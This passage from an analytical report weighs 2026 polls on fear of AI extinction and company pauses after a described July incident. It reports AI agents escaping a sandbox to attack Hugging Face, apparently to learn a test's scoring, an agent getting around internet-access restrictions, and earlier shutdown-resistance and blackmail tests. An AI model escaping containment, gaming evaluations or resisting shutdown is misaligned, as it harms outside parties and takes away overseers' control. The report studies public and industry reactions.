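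The difference between these results and the earlier poll from The Argument, which Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, doesn't necessarily mean that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer.

| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
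| 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
| Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% said very or somewhat |

All three results could have come from people whose views never changed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could tell the first pollster that it is unlikely, the second that the risk is moderate because the stakes are so high, and the third that they are somewhat concerned.

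Support for a pause also depended on the options each poll gave. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, which offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing.

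Quinnipiac also asked a question more relevant to the July attack, which was whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing harm. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and agents for 33%, and the CBS poll found the same order. Two months after hundreds of agents had attacked a company without anybody telling them to, most people were still more worried about humans misusing AI. An off switch offers less protection against misuse, because the person misusing the system may also control the switch.

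### Questions asked more than once

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question, in the same words, before and after July. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm, which the pollster describes as little changed. This is decent evidence that the summer's events did not transform opinion about AI in general, but weak evidence about fear of losing control, because a person can think that rogue agents threaten civilisation and still find AI useful in daily life.

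The Straits Times reports that 39% of the 1,277 adults in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone would produce a difference of at least three points roughly one time in eight. The change since August is also a poor measure of the Hugging Face incident's effect, because OpenAI's role was already known by then. Any real rise between August and 20 September, when the poll ended, is more likely to reflect what happened in those weeks.

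The poll question closest to this report's subject comes from YouGov, which asked 20,810 adults in 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of those adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

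The incidents can explain at most part of the 19-point rise. Concern was already growing in 2025, when YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. The incidents also don't easily explain why one side moved and the other didn't, since both could read about the same break-in. Party politics may explain more. The Straits Times notes that Donald Trump supports fast development, while Senator Bernie Sanders has called for federal action. But Trump's ally Steve Bannon has also called for action, so the division doesn't strictly follow party lines.

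YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a separate poll between 18 and 21 September. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is much wider than the two-point gap in Politico's poll in the share calling AI's risk to humanity moderate. The share choosing "very serious" may reflect differences in how strongly people feel that the share choosing a milder answer does not show.

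Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series, although it ends just before the incidents. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in the summer of 2023. It then hardly changed, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in late June 2026.

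Pew ran its 2025 survey between 9 and 15 June, a few weeks after Palisade's first shutdown results and Anthropic's blackmail test had made international news. Answers to its question about AI in daily life showed no sign that those demonstrations had alarmed the public, but the question may be too broad to pick up a change in fear of uncontrolled AI. Still, the contrast with 2023 suggests that a product millions of people could try affected the general mood far more than reports of laboratory tests did.

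Opinions about AI's effect on jobs did change before July. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. People worried about work may also answer other questions about AI more negatively, so even a clear rise in concern after July might not have been caused by rogue agents.

In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63%. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% said so. Because the polls came from different pollsters, they can't establish a trend, but they can rule out some large changes. Differences in wording or method could hide a modest shift, but to hide a twenty-point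 shift they would have to be very large and happen to offset the change.

Poll answers were already pessimistic before summer 2026, which weakens the case for a sudden awakening. Android Central's headline on an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo was that most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". If more than half expected destruction, at least 11% gave both answers. The two answers are compatible, since a machine needn't be cleverer than people to kill them, but they suggest that many people had something other than Omohundro's capable goal-pursuer in mind.

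The best chance of a proper before-and-after comparison may come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose panel members are recruited at random rather than volunteering. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of the same core questions, with 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second wave ended the day before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. A third wave would have an unusually clean baseline, though its results could also reflect other events after July.

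In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, saying AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity. Other employees gave similar warnings, and on 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. Politico's poll began the next day. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also linked its poll to that week's warnings. The September polls may therefore have measured how people reacted to worried experts more than to the agents.

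The effect of the agent incidents can't be fully separated from the effect of experts' worries, because the agents may be part of what worried the experts. The best evidence on how the break-in persuades people still comes from the Engagious focus groups, because their participants were at least responding to it directly.

### What the companies said and did

It is easier to show that AI companies changed their policies after the incidents than that anyone at those companies changed their beliefs. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the Politico poll, names the July attack on Hugging Face as one of the reasons for alarm. It also describes Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a "swarm" of uncontrolled models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This resembles the July attack on a vastly larger scale, so the attack may well have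 shaped his thinking about the danger. But Amodei had been warning about AI for years, and The Blaze gives warnings from current and former Anthropic employees as the immediate cause of his call to slow down.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed that companies should pace AI development. According to Kommersant, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. A company risks little by calling for a general slowdown, especially if it expects its rivals to refuse. Giving up a public share sale could cost it a lot of money, so that decision is better evidence of what the company believes, unless it had other reasons to wait.

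OpenAI also announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, which it linked to the incident. By then OpenAI was under pressure from Congress, and any company whose software had hacked another company would have had legal reasons to be careful. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI took the loss of control seriously, but not that anyone there had become more confident in the catastrophe claim.

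The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Here too, without his estimate from June, nobody can tell whether his view had changed. A developer could easily have collected such estimates from its staff every few months, and they would now be much more informative than public statements made during a crisis.

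### People who did not move

LeCun made a serious point when he blamed OpenAI's leaky sandbox for the break-in. An escape from a badly built sandbox is weak evidence about a well-built one, and a sceptic who already expected early mistakes has no reason to be shocked by one. But his claim that the agents only did what people had asked fits poorly with METR's account, in which OpenAI set the agents a hacking test and they attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

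The sceptical forecasters of 2023 could also keep their views without contradicting themselves. They had described a finding by evaluators that would shift their views, and the break-in matches only part of that description, because METR's explanation of the attack doesn't establish that the agents could evade an attempt to switch them off.

Others reject a slowdown without disputing the danger. The Blaze reports that Trump opposed Sanders's proposal to ban artificial superintelligence, arguing that America should lead the AI race. Someone can accept that agents sometimes escape and still think it would be worse for China to have the most capable ones. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 23% thought it was more important for the United States to stay ahead than to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 73% put safety first.

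In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the public saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Among people on the right, the minimum is 17%. Some people who saw a risk may not have chosen a pause because they think it wouldn't work. Kommersant notes that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, American competition law might treat it as collusion.

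Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, read the same poll and cautioned against treating majority opinion as a guide to whether AI will destroy humanity. He took it as a sign of deep negative feeling about AI. His reading is fair, because a person who dislikes data centres and distrusts technology companies may choose the most alarming answer. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some of the 73% who feared for human survival were presumably expressing that distrust.

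If LeCun's comparison with early jetliners is right, escapes should become rarer as developers improve their sandboxes, even though the agents are getting better at hacking. OpenAI's September case came after the company had tightened its controls, which is some evidence against his view. But two months is a short time to judge an engineering effort, and aircraft designers needed much longer.
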